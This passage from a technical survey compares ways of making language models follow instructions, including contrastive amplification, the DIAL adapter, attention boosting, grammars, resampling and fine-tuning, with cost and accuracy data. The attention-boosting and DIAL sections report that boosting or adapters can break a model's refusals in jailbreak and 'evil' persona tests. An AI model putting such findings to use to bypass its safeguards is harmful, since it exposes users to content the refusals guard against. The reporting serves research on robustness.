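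An instruction such as "Do not use the word Paris" may make the word more likely by mentioning it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B using 2,500 questions that each have one obvious one-word answer. For each question, Rana compared the probability of that word with and without an instruction that forbade it by name.

The ban usually worked, but less often when the forbidden word was the natural answer. The model used the word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. Under greedy decoding, the ban failed on 624 questions. It raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of these failures and 13% of the successes, or about one question in six overall.

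Rana did not test amplification, but the formula implies that it could backfire by making a banned word more likely. A small increase in strength raises a token's probability whenever its instruction signal is larger than the average signal across tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Among failures where the banned word had been unlikely, the ban raised its probability by 0.41 on average. If the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.51 and all other words lost probability in proportion, adding the signal once more would raise it to 0.91.

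In most failures, though, the word had been very likely, and the ban typically lowered its probability too little. If the word fell from 0.95 to 0.76, adding the signal once would lower it to 0.35. Amplification might therefore fix more violations than it causes, but we can't assume it helps with every forbidden word.

A developer can check this without running the model again, because amplification already computes both probabilities. If the forbidden word has a positive signal, it is safest not to amplify at that step. A reference prompt that also names the word, such as "You may use the word Paris", should cancel the effect of the mention and leave only the effect of the ban. Both suggestions still need testing.

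### Fluency and variety

Of the possible losses in quality, researchers suspect reduced fluency most often but measure it least. Dong and colleagues attribute the fall in IFEval scores at a strength of 2 to less coherent text, but none of their five tests measures coherence. Checking an answer for commas, for example, doesn't show whether it is coherent.

The evidence is better for a loss of variety. For example, a model using guidance solved a smaller share of programming tasks at least once in 100 attempts. Sanchez and colleagues saw many tasks that the model had solved occasionally without guidance but never solved with it. Guidance had made the model more consistent, including in its mistakes. This matters much more to someone who generates many candidates and picks the best than to someone who needs only one answer.

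Amplification can also change the text in unintended ways. *CONCOR* found that five methods of contrasting images all made descriptions wordier, with more adjectives, adverbs, numbers and spatial expressions. When a model continued a given opening, the share of continuations that mentioned something not in the picture rose from 20% with a plain opening to 32% with one that had more descriptive words but no additional objects. A change of style early in an answer can therefore lead to factual errors later.

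### When compliance and quality conflict

The shape of the compliance curve follows partly from the formula. *Lost in Contrast* includes a proof about its image contrast that also applies to instructions if one puts the instruction signal Δ in place of the contrast. Among all probability distributions q over the next token, the amplified one maximises

α⟨q, Δ⟩ − KL(q‖p)

Here p is the ordinary distribution and ⟨q, Δ⟩ is the average signal under q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p and is zero when they are the same. The strength therefore sets how much departure from p we accept for a higher average signal.

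When the strength α is small, the average signal rises by about αV and the departure from p is about ½α²V, where V is the variance of the signal under p. Doubling the strength therefore doubles the rise in the signal but quadruples the departure. The main-course example roughly follows this pattern.

| Strength | Probability of a meatless dish | Gain in average signal | Departure from ordinary distribution |
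|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

In this example, the user wants the answer to depart from the model's ordinary output, which tends to include meat. Whether a departure lowers quality depends on what a good answer requires apart from the instruction.

Compliance and quality tend to rise together when the amplified text determines the right answer. For example, a program that matches its description more closely also passes more tests. The early results of Sanchez and colleagues partly fit this pattern. At a strength of 0.5, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA improved from 91.1% to 95.1% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 47.8% to 54.2% on the harder half of another science test. Its score fell on TriviaQA, which also fits, because the model has to recall a fact that the question doesn't contain.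 But its score also fell on yes-or-no questions about a passage, which doesn't fit, because those answers depend on the prompt.

Following an instruction more closely doesn't improve quality, and may reduce it, when the instruction governs the form of an answer but quality depends on the content. For example, an instruction to use a certain format or persona gives the model no information about arithmetic, so amplifying it can't improve the calculation and may disrupt it. Sanchez and colleagues saw this pattern at high weights in their arithmetic tests.

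Stronger compliance conflicts directly with quality when an instruction should apply only in some cases. For example, an assistant should refuse only off-topic questions, and a model should abstain only when it doesn't know the answer. The signal has to be strong in those cases and weak in others. Strengthening it in every case reduces missed refusals and abstentions but causes more unnecessary ones.

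Training can also improve quality without improving compliance. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of selecting a small, high-quality set of training examples. The selected sets raised scores for knowledge and answer quality, but not for compliance on IFEval, where training on all the data did best. A good quality score is therefore poor evidence of compliance, and vice versa, whatever method produced it.

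### What to measure beside compliance

A compliance score can include a minimum standard of quality. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, does this in its version of IFEval. An answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language scores zero, however many explicit instructions it follows. This catches complete breakdowns, but not fluent wrong answers or unjustified refusals.

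The following checklist covers the costs described above. Each measurement needs a result at a strength of 0 for comparison, from the same prompts.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Run about 200 problems with known answers under an instruction that does not ask for worse ones | Accuracy falls while the format stays right |
| Needless refusals | Count refusals of legitimate and of off-topic requests separately, and weight them by how common each is in real use | The overall score is stable but fewer legitimate requests get an answer |
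| Warranted abstentions | Record how many "don't know" answers concern questions that the model really can't answer | Abstentions rise faster than wrong answers fall |
| Overshooting | Look separately at prompts that the model already followed under ordinary decoding | Answers that were right become too short, too simple or too extreme |
| Other instructions | Check the requests and constraints that the method did not amplify | The answer fits the system prompt but no longer addresses the question |
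| Fluency | Have readers compare pairs of answers without knowing the method, and count repetition, wrong-language text and answers cut off by the length limit | Readers prefer the ordinary answers, or the strict and loose scores drift apart |
| Variety | Generate at least ten answers per prompt, and count the distinct ones and the prompts with at least one good answer | The first attempt improves but the best of ten gets worse |
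| Forbidden words | Compare each word's probability with and without the ban | The ban makes the word more likely |
| Trivial strategies | Calculate the score for always refusing, always abstaining or always saying yes | A trivial strategy comes close to the method or beats it |

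## Paying for the second model run, and avoiding it

Besides any loss in quality, amplification roughly doubles the arithmetic because it requires a reference run. Waiting time increases by anywhere from a few per cent to more than 100 per cent, depending on how busy the hardware is.

### What the second run costs

To produce one token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and the graphics processor (GPU) has to read every parameter from its memory. For example, a model might have 7 billion parameters of two bytes each and run on a GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second and performs 200 trillion operations per second. Reading the 14 gigabytes of parameters then takes 7 ms, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 ms. With batching, the GPU reads the parameters once and uses them for many texts at the same time. If reading and arithmetic overlap, each step takes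 as long as the slower of the two.

| Answers written at once | Reading | Arithmetic, one run | Arithmetic, two runs | Time per step, one run | Time per step, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.14 ms | 7 ms | 7 ms |
| 200 | 7 ms | 14 ms | 28 ms | 14 ms | 28 ms |

With a single user, the reference run uses time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. A server with 200 users has no idle time left, so every step takes twice as long.

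Each run also needs its own key–value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In a model with 32 layers, and keys and values of 4,096 two-byte numbers each, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 1 gigabyte for a text of 2,000 tokens. A 40-gigabyte GPU has 26 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for about 25 such texts with ordinary decoding and 12 with amplification. Many newer models have much smaller caches, but the second run still doubles the memory needed for them.

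The two runs can share the cache for everything before the instruction, because a token's entries depend only on the text up to that point. If a long document comes first and the instruction last, the second run adds little memory beyond the cache for the answer. If the runs begin with different system prompts, they can't share any of the cache.

*DIAL* compares guidance with ordinary decoding for Gemma-2-9B on an H200 GPU. The measurements used vLLM, an open program for serving models to many users.

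| Requests processed together | Time per token | Answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 times | 86% |
| 32 | 1.45 times | 66% |
| 128 | 2.06 times | 47% |
| 256 | 2.40 times | 41% |

The slowdown starts earlier than in the invented example, probably because the GPU also has to read the cache for every text, and amplification doubles that cache. Two runs alone would not explain a ratio above 2. The rest may come from the instruction, which makes one of the prompts longer, and from the time needed to combine two sets of logits. With 256 requests in a batch, an operator would need about 2.4 times as many GPUs for the same traffic. In a second program, from Hugging Face, guidance ran out of memory at this batch size.

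Fang and colleagues timed IntentCoding on a single A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, running each test five times on the CodeConstraints tasks.

| Decoding method | Time per token (ms) | Total time, CodeLlama (s) | Total time, DeepSeek-Coder (s) | Total time, Qwen2.5-Coder (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 45–46 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| IntentCoding, beam of one | 49 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
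| Beam search, beam of four | 49–50 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| IntentCoding, beam of four | 51 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

With a beam of four, IntentCoding processes eight texts at every step, yet each step took only 11% to 14% longer than with greedy decoding. An increase this small is expected on a lightly loaded GPU. Software overhead probably also masked some of the extra time, since an A100 should read a model of this size in roughly 10 ms. These timings are a poor guide to the slowdown on a busy server.

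IntentCoding took less total time than beam search only because its answers ended sooner. Beam search nearly always ran to the 256-token limit. With answers of equal length, IntentCoding would have been 2% to 4% slower. Compared with greedy decoding, it took about 40% longer with CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, but 14% less time with Qwen2.5-Coder, whose answers became shorter.

### Getting access to the logits

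Amplification requires the logits from both runs at every step and control over which token comes next. Anyone who runs an open model has access to the logits and can control the next token. *DIAL* submitted the two prompts of each request to vLLM as a pair in the same batch.

Fang and colleagues write that they worked mainly with open models because popular closed models provide no token-level logits or only limited information about them.

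A short list of likely tokens is only a partial substitute. If an interface returns the 20 most likely tokens with their log probabilities, and the plausibility threshold is 0.1, the list contains every candidate whenever the top token has a probability of at least 0.35. But the tokens that the instruction promotes most may be missing from the reference run's list, because they were unlikely without the instruction. Their reference probability can't be higher than the lowest one listed, so the program can calculate only a minimum for their signal. It would also have to send two requests for every token, or 600 for a 300-token answer, and the interface would have to let it continue a partial answer. Before planning around a closed model, developers should check the provider's current documentation for both the token list and the ability to continue a partial answer.

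### Guiding only part of the answer

If guidance stops for good after the first quarter of an answer, generating the answer takes about 1.25 times as much computation as it would without guidance, instead of twice as much, and the GPU can clear the second cache. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) tested whether guidance can stop early in LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right.

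For each prompt, the researchers guided the first part of the process at a strength of 2, switched guidance off and let the model finish. They repeated this to estimate how often the final text met the constraint. A prompt's commitment horizon is the earliest point from which guidance can be switched off at any time without lowering the success rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

The effect of guidance varied within each of the 13 sets of 200 prompts. Some prompts succeeded without it, some needed it, some failed either way and some did worse with it. When guidance helped, it often helped early. For prompts where the researchers found a horizon before the end of decoding, stopping guidance at that point kept any loss within a preset margin on all 13 sets, even with many positions still blank.

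Their analysis also shows when a guided step helps. At a small strength w, one step changes the probability of eventual success by approximately

w × Cov(δ, q)

Here δ is the guidance signal for each possible next step, and q is the probability of success after that step if the model continues without guidance. Suppose two options are equally likely, with signals of +1 and −1 and success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The covariance is 0.2, so guidance with a strength of 0.1 raises the probability of success from 0.60 to about 0.62. Guidance would not change this probability if both options led to success equally often, and would lower it if the signal favoured the worse option.

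The method isn't yet practical for saving computing power, because finding a prompt's horizon requires generating many complete answers. The result may also not carry over to ordinary models, which can't determine the end of a text before they reach it. Guidance towards writing in French could probably stop after a few sentences, but guidance towards a closing phrase would have to continue until the end or resume there.

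The program could skip the reference run at steps where amplification can't change the choice. With a plausibility threshold of 0.1, this happens when the top token's ordinary probability exceeds 0.91, because no other token passes the threshold. But skipping only postpones most of the arithmetic, because the reference run has to process the skipped tokens before the program can use it again.

### Training an adapter to imitate guidance

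DIAL, released in October 2026, needs the second run only during training. It trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single run. The user sets the guidance level, which equals 1 + α, so level 1 (α = 0) imitates ordinary prompting.

The adapter edits the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given position. It does this at one layer near the middle, such as layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

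1. The model reads only the request, such as "How do vaccines work?" The adapter receives the instruction, "Keep it short", along with the level. The unchanged model processes the instruction once, and the adapter stores the resulting states.

2. At each token, the adapter applies the layer's own attention to the stored instruction states and the 16 most recent edited states. From the result it calculates a direction u and a threshold τ, which depends on the level.

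3. If the hidden state h already extends far enough in that direction, with ⟨u, h⟩ ≥ τ, the adapter leaves it alone. Otherwise, it replaces h with h + (τ − ⟨u, h⟩)u, which is the smallest change that reaches the threshold.

4. The adapter then shrinks the new state towards its original length, by an amount that it has also learned.

For example, if h is (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and τ is 5, the third step produces (5, 4). This increases the length from 5 to 6.4. Scaling this vector back to length 5 would give (3.9, 3.1).

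During training, the model with the adapter writes answers at 24 randomly chosen levels for each pair of instruction and request. At every position in these answers, the unchanged model calculates its probabilities with and without the instruction, and the guidance formula combines them into a target. Training changes only the adapter, bringing the adapted model's probabilities closer to the target while penalising large edits. Because the adapted model trains on its own answers, it learns to handle the kind of text it will later have to continue. This training doesn't require example answers written by people or a judge.

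The levels range from 0.5 to 2 because guidance had little effect at the low end and reduced fluency at the high end. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B to work 100 unfamiliar concepts into its answers, and had three judge models score the results from 0 to 2. At level 0.5, guidance scored 0.23 for expressing the concept, close to the 0.14 the model scored without any instruction. Raising the level from 1 to 2 lowered fluency from 1.58 to 1.27. The overall score, which combines the concept, the user's request and fluency, peaked at 1.34 at level 1.625 and fell to 1.23 at level 2.5.

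| Method | Level | Concept | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1 | 1.13 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| Guidance | 2 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| DIAL alone | 1 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| DIAL alone | 2 | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Prompt and DIAL | 1 | 1.58 | 1.43 | 1.49 |

DIAL expressed the concepts less strongly than guidance at the same level, probably because it edits only one layer, while an instruction in the prompt affects every layer. But the level still gave fine control, with the concept score rising steadily from 0.20 at level 0.5 to 1.42 at level 2. Asking the model in words to follow the instruction more or less strongly changed the score by at most 0.21.

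DIAL and guidance were tested with different prompts, so the last row of the table doesn't show that DIAL is better. The prompt used with DIAL scored 1.31 overall by itself, and the prompts used for guidance scored 1.16. Using a better prompt improved the overall score about as much as doubling the level did.

For personas and checkable instructions, the researchers trained one adapter per model on 98,625 instructions. Judges scored seven unfamiliar personas from 0 to 100. With Gemma, DIAL alone reached 90.9 at level 2, close to the 92.6 of an ordinary prompt, but its coherence was lower (73.9 compared with 84.2). With Llama 3.1 8B, DIAL alone reached only 53.6, compared with 91.9 for prompting.

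Llama also wrote garbled text in 42% of its persona answers at level 1 when sampling from its whole vocabulary. Limiting sampling to the 64 most likely tokens solved the problem. Training had compared only the top 64 tokens from each set of probabilities, so it may not have controlled the adapter's effect on unlikely tokens.

An adapter can also weaken a model's refusal. Phi-4 scored 0 on the "evil" persona when the prompt asked for it, but 24 when the instruction came only through the adapter at level 2.

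On IFEval, DIAL worked much better when the instruction also stayed in the prompt. The adapter's effect then adds to the prompt's, so its level corresponds roughly to the strength α. The table gives the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction under the strict check.

| Model | Prompt alone | Guidance, α = 0.5 | Prompt and DIAL, level 0.5 | Guidance, α = 1 | Prompt and DIAL, level 1 | DIAL alone, level 2 |
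|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 47.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 61.7 | 72.1 | 63.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 43.3 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 83.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 81.1 | 85.6 | 57.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.4 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 40.9 |

At a strength of 1, guidance gained 4.6 points on average and DIAL with the prompt gained 4.1, so the adapter kept most of the benefit without the second run. But about nine tenths of guidance's total gain came from Phi-4 and Ministral, which started with the lowest scores. The smaller differences deserve little weight. Guidance at level 1 should give the same result as the prompt alone, yet the two differed by up to 2.4 points because they ran on different software.

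These results also make the 8.5-point gain that Dong and colleagues found with Llama look less typical. Without amplification, Llama followed 71.8% of the individual instructions in their test and 81.1% in the *DIAL* tests, so the *DIAL* tests left fewer failures to correct.

DIAL was much weaker without the instruction in the prompt, especially when exact words mattered. At level 2, Gemma with DIAL alone followed 85% of instructions about upper and lower case, compared with 72% with the prompt alone. But when a given word had to appear in a given position, it succeeded in only 11% of cases, compared with 89% with the prompt alone. The adapter seems able to convey a general property of the text but not its exact wording.

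The IFEval gains may be partly due to overlap with the training data, which covered all 25 of the benchmark's instruction types, though not the same sentences. On IFBench, a second benchmark whose instruction types were not in the adapter's training data, adding DIAL at level 1 changed the share of instructions followed by between −4.3 and +4.4 points, with an average gain of about half a point across the six models. Guidance involves no training, so new instruction types don't put it at the same disadvantage.

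DIAL achieves its main aim of reducing the extra computation. In vLLM, it kept 96% to 99% of ordinary throughput at every batch size, and the time per token hardly changed. The first token took 1.17 to 1.45 times as long with 32 or more requests, because the adapter also edits every position in the prompt. Training the concept adapter for Gemma took 4.06 GPU-hours. On a server handling 256 requests at once, DIAL would save that much computing time over guidance in about three hours of ordinary decoding work. It requires access to the model's hidden states, which rules out closed models more firmly than the need for logits does.

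### Using contrast to write training data

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, moved the extra computation to an even earlier stage. Their method, CoDIT, has a teacher model write answers by contrastive decoding and then trains a student model on them. The trained student runs alone and needs no more computation than usual.

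CoDIT doesn't contrast two prompts. It gives the same request to a finished chat model and to an earlier version of that model, which has not yet had its training as an assistant. At each step it picks the token whose log probability differs most between them:

log p_chat(v) − log p_base(v)

Only tokens at least 4% to 7% as likely as the chat model's top token are eligible. The rule has no separate term for the ordinary logits, so it is equivalent to amplification at unlimited strength among the eligible tokens. The difference also includes everything that assistant training changed, rather than just the effect of a particular instruction. Dong and colleagues wanted to push answers away from the habits learned in that training.

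The researchers generated answers to about 250,000 requests from real chats and tested nine teacher-student pairs. On WildBench, where a judge model scores answers to difficult user requests, students trained on CoDIT's answers averaged 48.9, compared with 45.3 for students trained on the teacher's ordinary answers and 46.7 for those trained on the best of five ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, a smaller test, students trained on CoDIT's answers scored higher than those trained on ordinary answers in only five of the nine pairs.

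The average gain from CoDIT varied considerably with the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, seven pairs gained 3.8 points on the full WildBench set. When the researchers rescored the same pairs on 300 WildBench questions with GPT-5.5, the gain was 1.1 points. Both tests measure general helpfulness, so they are only indirect evidence that the students follow specific constraints more closely.

Generating the data took 1.57 times as long as ordinary decoding and twice as much memory, which Ichinose and colleagues multiply to get 3.14 times the resources. Choosing the best of five answers took 10 times the resources of ordinary decoding, including the judge. One data set can train any number of students, even ones with a different architecture from the teacher's. But users can't adjust the strength afterwards, as they can with guidance or DIAL, because training builds it into the student.

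## Deciding between amplification and other remedies

If a short program can check whether an answer follows the instruction, generating another answer after a failed check usually takes less computation than amplification, which runs the model twice for every token. If the instruction specifies the form of the output, a grammar can enforce it. Training takes more work but can fix failures that amplification barely reduces. Amplification is best suited to instructions about tone, persona or content that no program can check, when the operator is using an open model but can't retrain it.

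Moving the instruction from the system prompt to the user's message adds no computation, so it is worth trying first. Mu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B satisfied all the constraints in 66.6% of cases when they were in the system prompt and 77.9% when they were at the start of the user's message, a gain as large as the best guidance setting achieved. DeepSeek V3 rose from 72.8% to 83.8% and GPT-4o from 78.1% to 84.3%. Dong and colleagues found almost no difference between the two positions, even with the same Llama model, so the benefit may depend on how one rewrites the prompt. Constraints in a user's message also lose the priority that a system prompt should have over later requests.

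### Boosting attention to the instruction

Attention boosting needs only one forward pass per token because it changes the attention weights inside the model. Adding a constant c to a token's attention score before the softmax multiplies that token's unnormalized weight by e^c, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

PASTA (post-hoc attention steering), a method from 2023, multiplies the attention weight of everything outside the instruction by 0.01 in selected attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer. To find suitable heads, the developer has to steer them one at a time and measure the results, which takes about 1,000 training examples per task, according to Tian and Zhang.

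*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which works in all attention heads and needs no such search. The user sets a target share of attention for the instruction, normally 0.1. Wherever the current share ψ is below the target, SpotLight adds log(target/ψ) to the instruction's attention scores.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) add the same constant B everywhere. Their method, InstABoost, multiplies the instruction's weight by M = e^B before rescaling, and they tried values of M up to 20. The table shows how each method changes the instruction's share of attention in one head.

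| Share before | PASTA, in a selected head | SpotLight, target 0.1 | InstABoost, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| 4% | 81% | 9.4% | 11% |
| 20% | 96% | 20% | 43% |

PASTA's factor of 0.01 is equivalent to an M of 100, so a selected head that already put some attention on the instruction ends up with almost none on anything else. SpotLight leaves a head alone if it already puts enough attention on the instruction, but forces up the instruction's share in heads that put almost none there. Those heads may have another function, such as tracking what the user asked. InstABoost barely changes them, though it also increases shares that were already high.

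Guardieiro and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simplified model in which instructions and other text act as competing rules. If m instruction rules and k other rules apply at some step, boosting raises the strength that the other rules need to override the instruction by a factor of about

(m·e^B + k)/(m + k)

With two instruction rules, eight others and M = 5, the factor is 1.8, and the other rules' share of the attention falls from 80% to 44%. If those rules contain the user's question, the answer may become less relevant to it. In a small transformer trained on logic puzzles, larger boosts made the instructions harder to override, and accuracy on ordinary puzzles fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at an M of about 12. Accuracy would probably fall more on real questions, because an answer has to combine many details from the prompt.

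SpotLight raised the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction. The gain was 5 to 11 points in each of the seven models that Venkateswaran and Contractor tested. The average rose from 43.0% to 50.7%, compared with 43.9% for PASTA. In five-turn conversations, SpotLight reduced the average drop in accuracy between the first and last turns from 18.2% to 9.3%.

The scores without SpotLight are oddly low, however. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42% under the loose check, but 73.6% under the strict one in the *DIAL* tests. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model separate the instructions from the tasks. This may have damaged some prompts, and SpotLight may have partly repaired that damage. They also report better answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs, but there they boosted the facts needed for the answer, and users seldom know in advance where those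 facts are.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. The scores are the percentage of answers that showed the requested behaviour.

| Kind of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Answering questions | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
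| Jailbreak | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |

Outside the jailbreak tasks, InstABoost clearly helped only with emotion, and probably with personas. On the jailbreak tasks, success apparently means answering a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse, so a boost strengthens an instruction to drop the safeguards as readily as any other. Adding a random vector to the model's internal state succeeded even more often, in 82.5% of cases, so InstABoost's jailbreak results may be due more to refusals being easy to disrupt than to better instruction following.

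Boosting an instruction too strongly makes the model overemphasize it. When told to sound sad and asked to define art, Llama with a SpotLight target of 0.4 wrote about feeling sad and never mentioned art. With a target of 0.2, it answered the question. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, PASTA made two of the seven models refuse every harmless question, while SpotLight slightly increased the average share of harmless questions answered.

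Xiang's October 2026 experiments show a similar side effect. The system prompt told small Qwen2.5 chat models to answer only in French. Xiang's boost grows with the length of the text, and at the strength used it multiplies the weight of a 20-token prompt by about 10 once the text reaches 2,000 tokens. In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of samples that stayed fully in French for 2,048 tokens rose from 31% to 94%. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. A program that only identifies the language would count this French commentary as a success.

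The test exaggerated the problem, because it made the model keep writing after its story had ended. In conversations where replies could end naturally, the model didn't mention the instruction more than usual in the later turns. The benefit was also smaller in these conversations. With the stronger of two boosts, 29 of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 25 without a boost, a difference that could be due to chance.

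Direct comparisons favour amplification, but they tested older attention methods, not SpotLight or InstABoost. Tian and Zhang measured a much smaller gain for PASTA than for SPA on programming tasks. Mu and colleagues tried split-softmax, which also raises the attention on the system prompt, and saw little improvement in tests where guidance helped. Attention boosting therefore makes most sense for tone, language or persona on a busy server, where a second run would add a lot of computation. It requires access to the model's attention computation. A constant boost should also be easier to fit into fast serving software than SpotLight, which first has to calculate how much attention the instructions already receive.

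### Restricting the allowed tokens

A grammar can guarantee the form of an answer. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to valid text and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity, so their probability becomes zero. The grammar may describe JSON (a common format for structured data), a programming language or a fixed list of labels. The method needs only one run of the model. Many commercial providers offer it for JSON, so users don't always need access to the logits.

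Output in a valid format can still be wrong. If the restaurant's assistant must return a dish and a field stating whether it contains meat, a grammar can force that field to read "false", but the dish may still be beef stew. The output would pass the format check and be more misleading than an ordinary mistake. Listing all the meatless dishes in the grammar would solve the problem, but only if someone has already identified them on the menu.

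Restricting tokens one at a time can also force the model into answers to which it assigns low probability. In the following example, only "grilled aubergine" and "lentil soup" are on the menu.

| First word | Probability | Allowed second word | Probability | Whole phrase | Share when sampling with the grammar | Share among valid phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grilled | 0.6 | aubergine | 0.05 | 0.03 | 60% | 8% |
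| lentil | 0.4 | soup | 0.90 | 0.36 | 40% | 92% |

The grammar allows both first words, so it doesn't change their probabilities. After "grilled", the model would almost always write "steak", but the grammar allows only "aubergine". Sampling therefore produces "grilled aubergine" 60% of the time, although the model gives the whole phrase "lentil soup" twelve times the probability. Greedy decoding always produces the less probable phrase, "grilled aubergine". Beam search with a beam of two would find "lentil soup" if it ranked phrases by their original probabilities. Discarding invalid answers and sampling again would give the shares in the last column.

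A format can also lower accuracy by requiring the answer before any reasoning, as when the first field of a form is the answer. It is safer to let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the final answer, or to put a field for the reasoning first. The size of the loss depends on the task, so the developer should measure accuracy with and without the grammar.

Bans on words are harder to enforce than formats. The program must block every way of splitting the word into tokens, and do the same for its capitalized and plural forms. Even then, a model that can't write "Paris" may write "the French capital" instead. Whether that breaks the instruction depends on why the user gave it.

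Grammars and amplification work well together because they solve different problems. The program first adds the instruction signal to the logits, then removes the tokens that the grammar forbids. In the restaurant's form, the grammar enforces the brackets and field names, while amplification makes a meatless dish more likely.

### Generating another answer and checking it

If a program can verify a constraint, the simplest remedy is to sample an answer, check it and try again if it fails. This works with any model, including closed ones. If an answer passes with probability p and the limit is two attempts, this method generates 1 + (1 − p) answers on average. At p = 0.55, that is 1.45 answers, while amplification always takes the equivalent of about 2.

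Extra attempts help more when failures are random than when the same prompts fail every time. The table compares two invented sets of prompts, both with a pass rate of 55% at the first attempt. In the even set, every prompt has a 55% chance of passing at each attempt. In the mixed set, 40% of the prompts always pass, 30% pass half the time and 30% never pass. The table gives the compute used per prompt, in units of one ordinary answer.

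| Attempts allowed | Even set, passed | Even set, average cost | Mixed set, passed | Mixed set, average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.45 | 62.5% | 1.45 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.8 | 70% | 4.0 |

Real tasks look more like the mixed set, as CodeLlama's results with ten candidates on HumanEval showed. Repeated sampling can't help with a prompt that the model never gets right, but amplification might, because it changes which answers are probable. Generating ten answers for each of a hundred typical prompts shows how common such prompts are. If few prompts fail all ten times, sampling several answers and checking them is enough.

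A developer can also wait until a check fails before using amplification. SPA normally works this way, and Tian and Zhang compared it with other methods for improving programs. Self-Edit and Self-Debugging work from error messages, Self-Planning has the model write a plan first, and ReAct alternates reasoning with planned actions.

| Method | Gain in solved tasks (points) | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
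| Ordinary decoding | 0 | 7.7 |
| SPA after a failed test | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Self-Debugging | 4.2 | 27.3 |
| Self-Planning | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Self-Edit | 1.8 | 26.4 |
| ReAct | 1.3 | 28.8 |
| PASTA | 1.2 | 48.8 |

The times for SPA and PASTA include a share of the time spent on tuning and profiling, which would shrink with longer use. SPA was the fastest of these methods because it generates a second program only when necessary and adds no plans or error messages to the prompt. The table does not include an ordinary second attempt with random sampling, which would take less time than SPA.

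Checking has practical drawbacks as well. The user can't see any of the answer until it passes, whereas an amplified answer can appear word by word. The checking program also has to measure what the user wants. It can count sentences, but an answer with the right number of sentences may be worse than the answer it replaced.

Asking the model to check itself is less reliable. Mu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to edit each of its answers to follow the system prompt better. Its score on System-IFEval rose from 66.2% to 70.4%, but its score fell from 54.9% to 50.5% in a test where users try to make the model break its rules, and from 55.5% to 51.5% in a game about guarding a password. The second pass may give a hostile message another chance to work.

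### Training the model

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it adds no computation at each decoding step. To train models to obey real system prompts, Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 prompts from public assistants and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the answers. Adding other datasets brought the total to about 151,000 examples for ordinary fine-tuning and 30,000 pairs of better and worse answers for DPO.

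They then tested the trained models and guidance on the same benchmarks. System-IFEval and the distractor test were also used in the experiments on strength. The 239 handwritten cases use realistic system prompts, and about half add a list of banned words. In the rules test and the password game, users try to talk the model out of its instructions. All scores are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

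| Version | System-IFEval | Distractors | Handwritten | Rules | Password game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 66.2 | 61.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| Guidance, best strength for each test | 77.2 | 78.8 | 57.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
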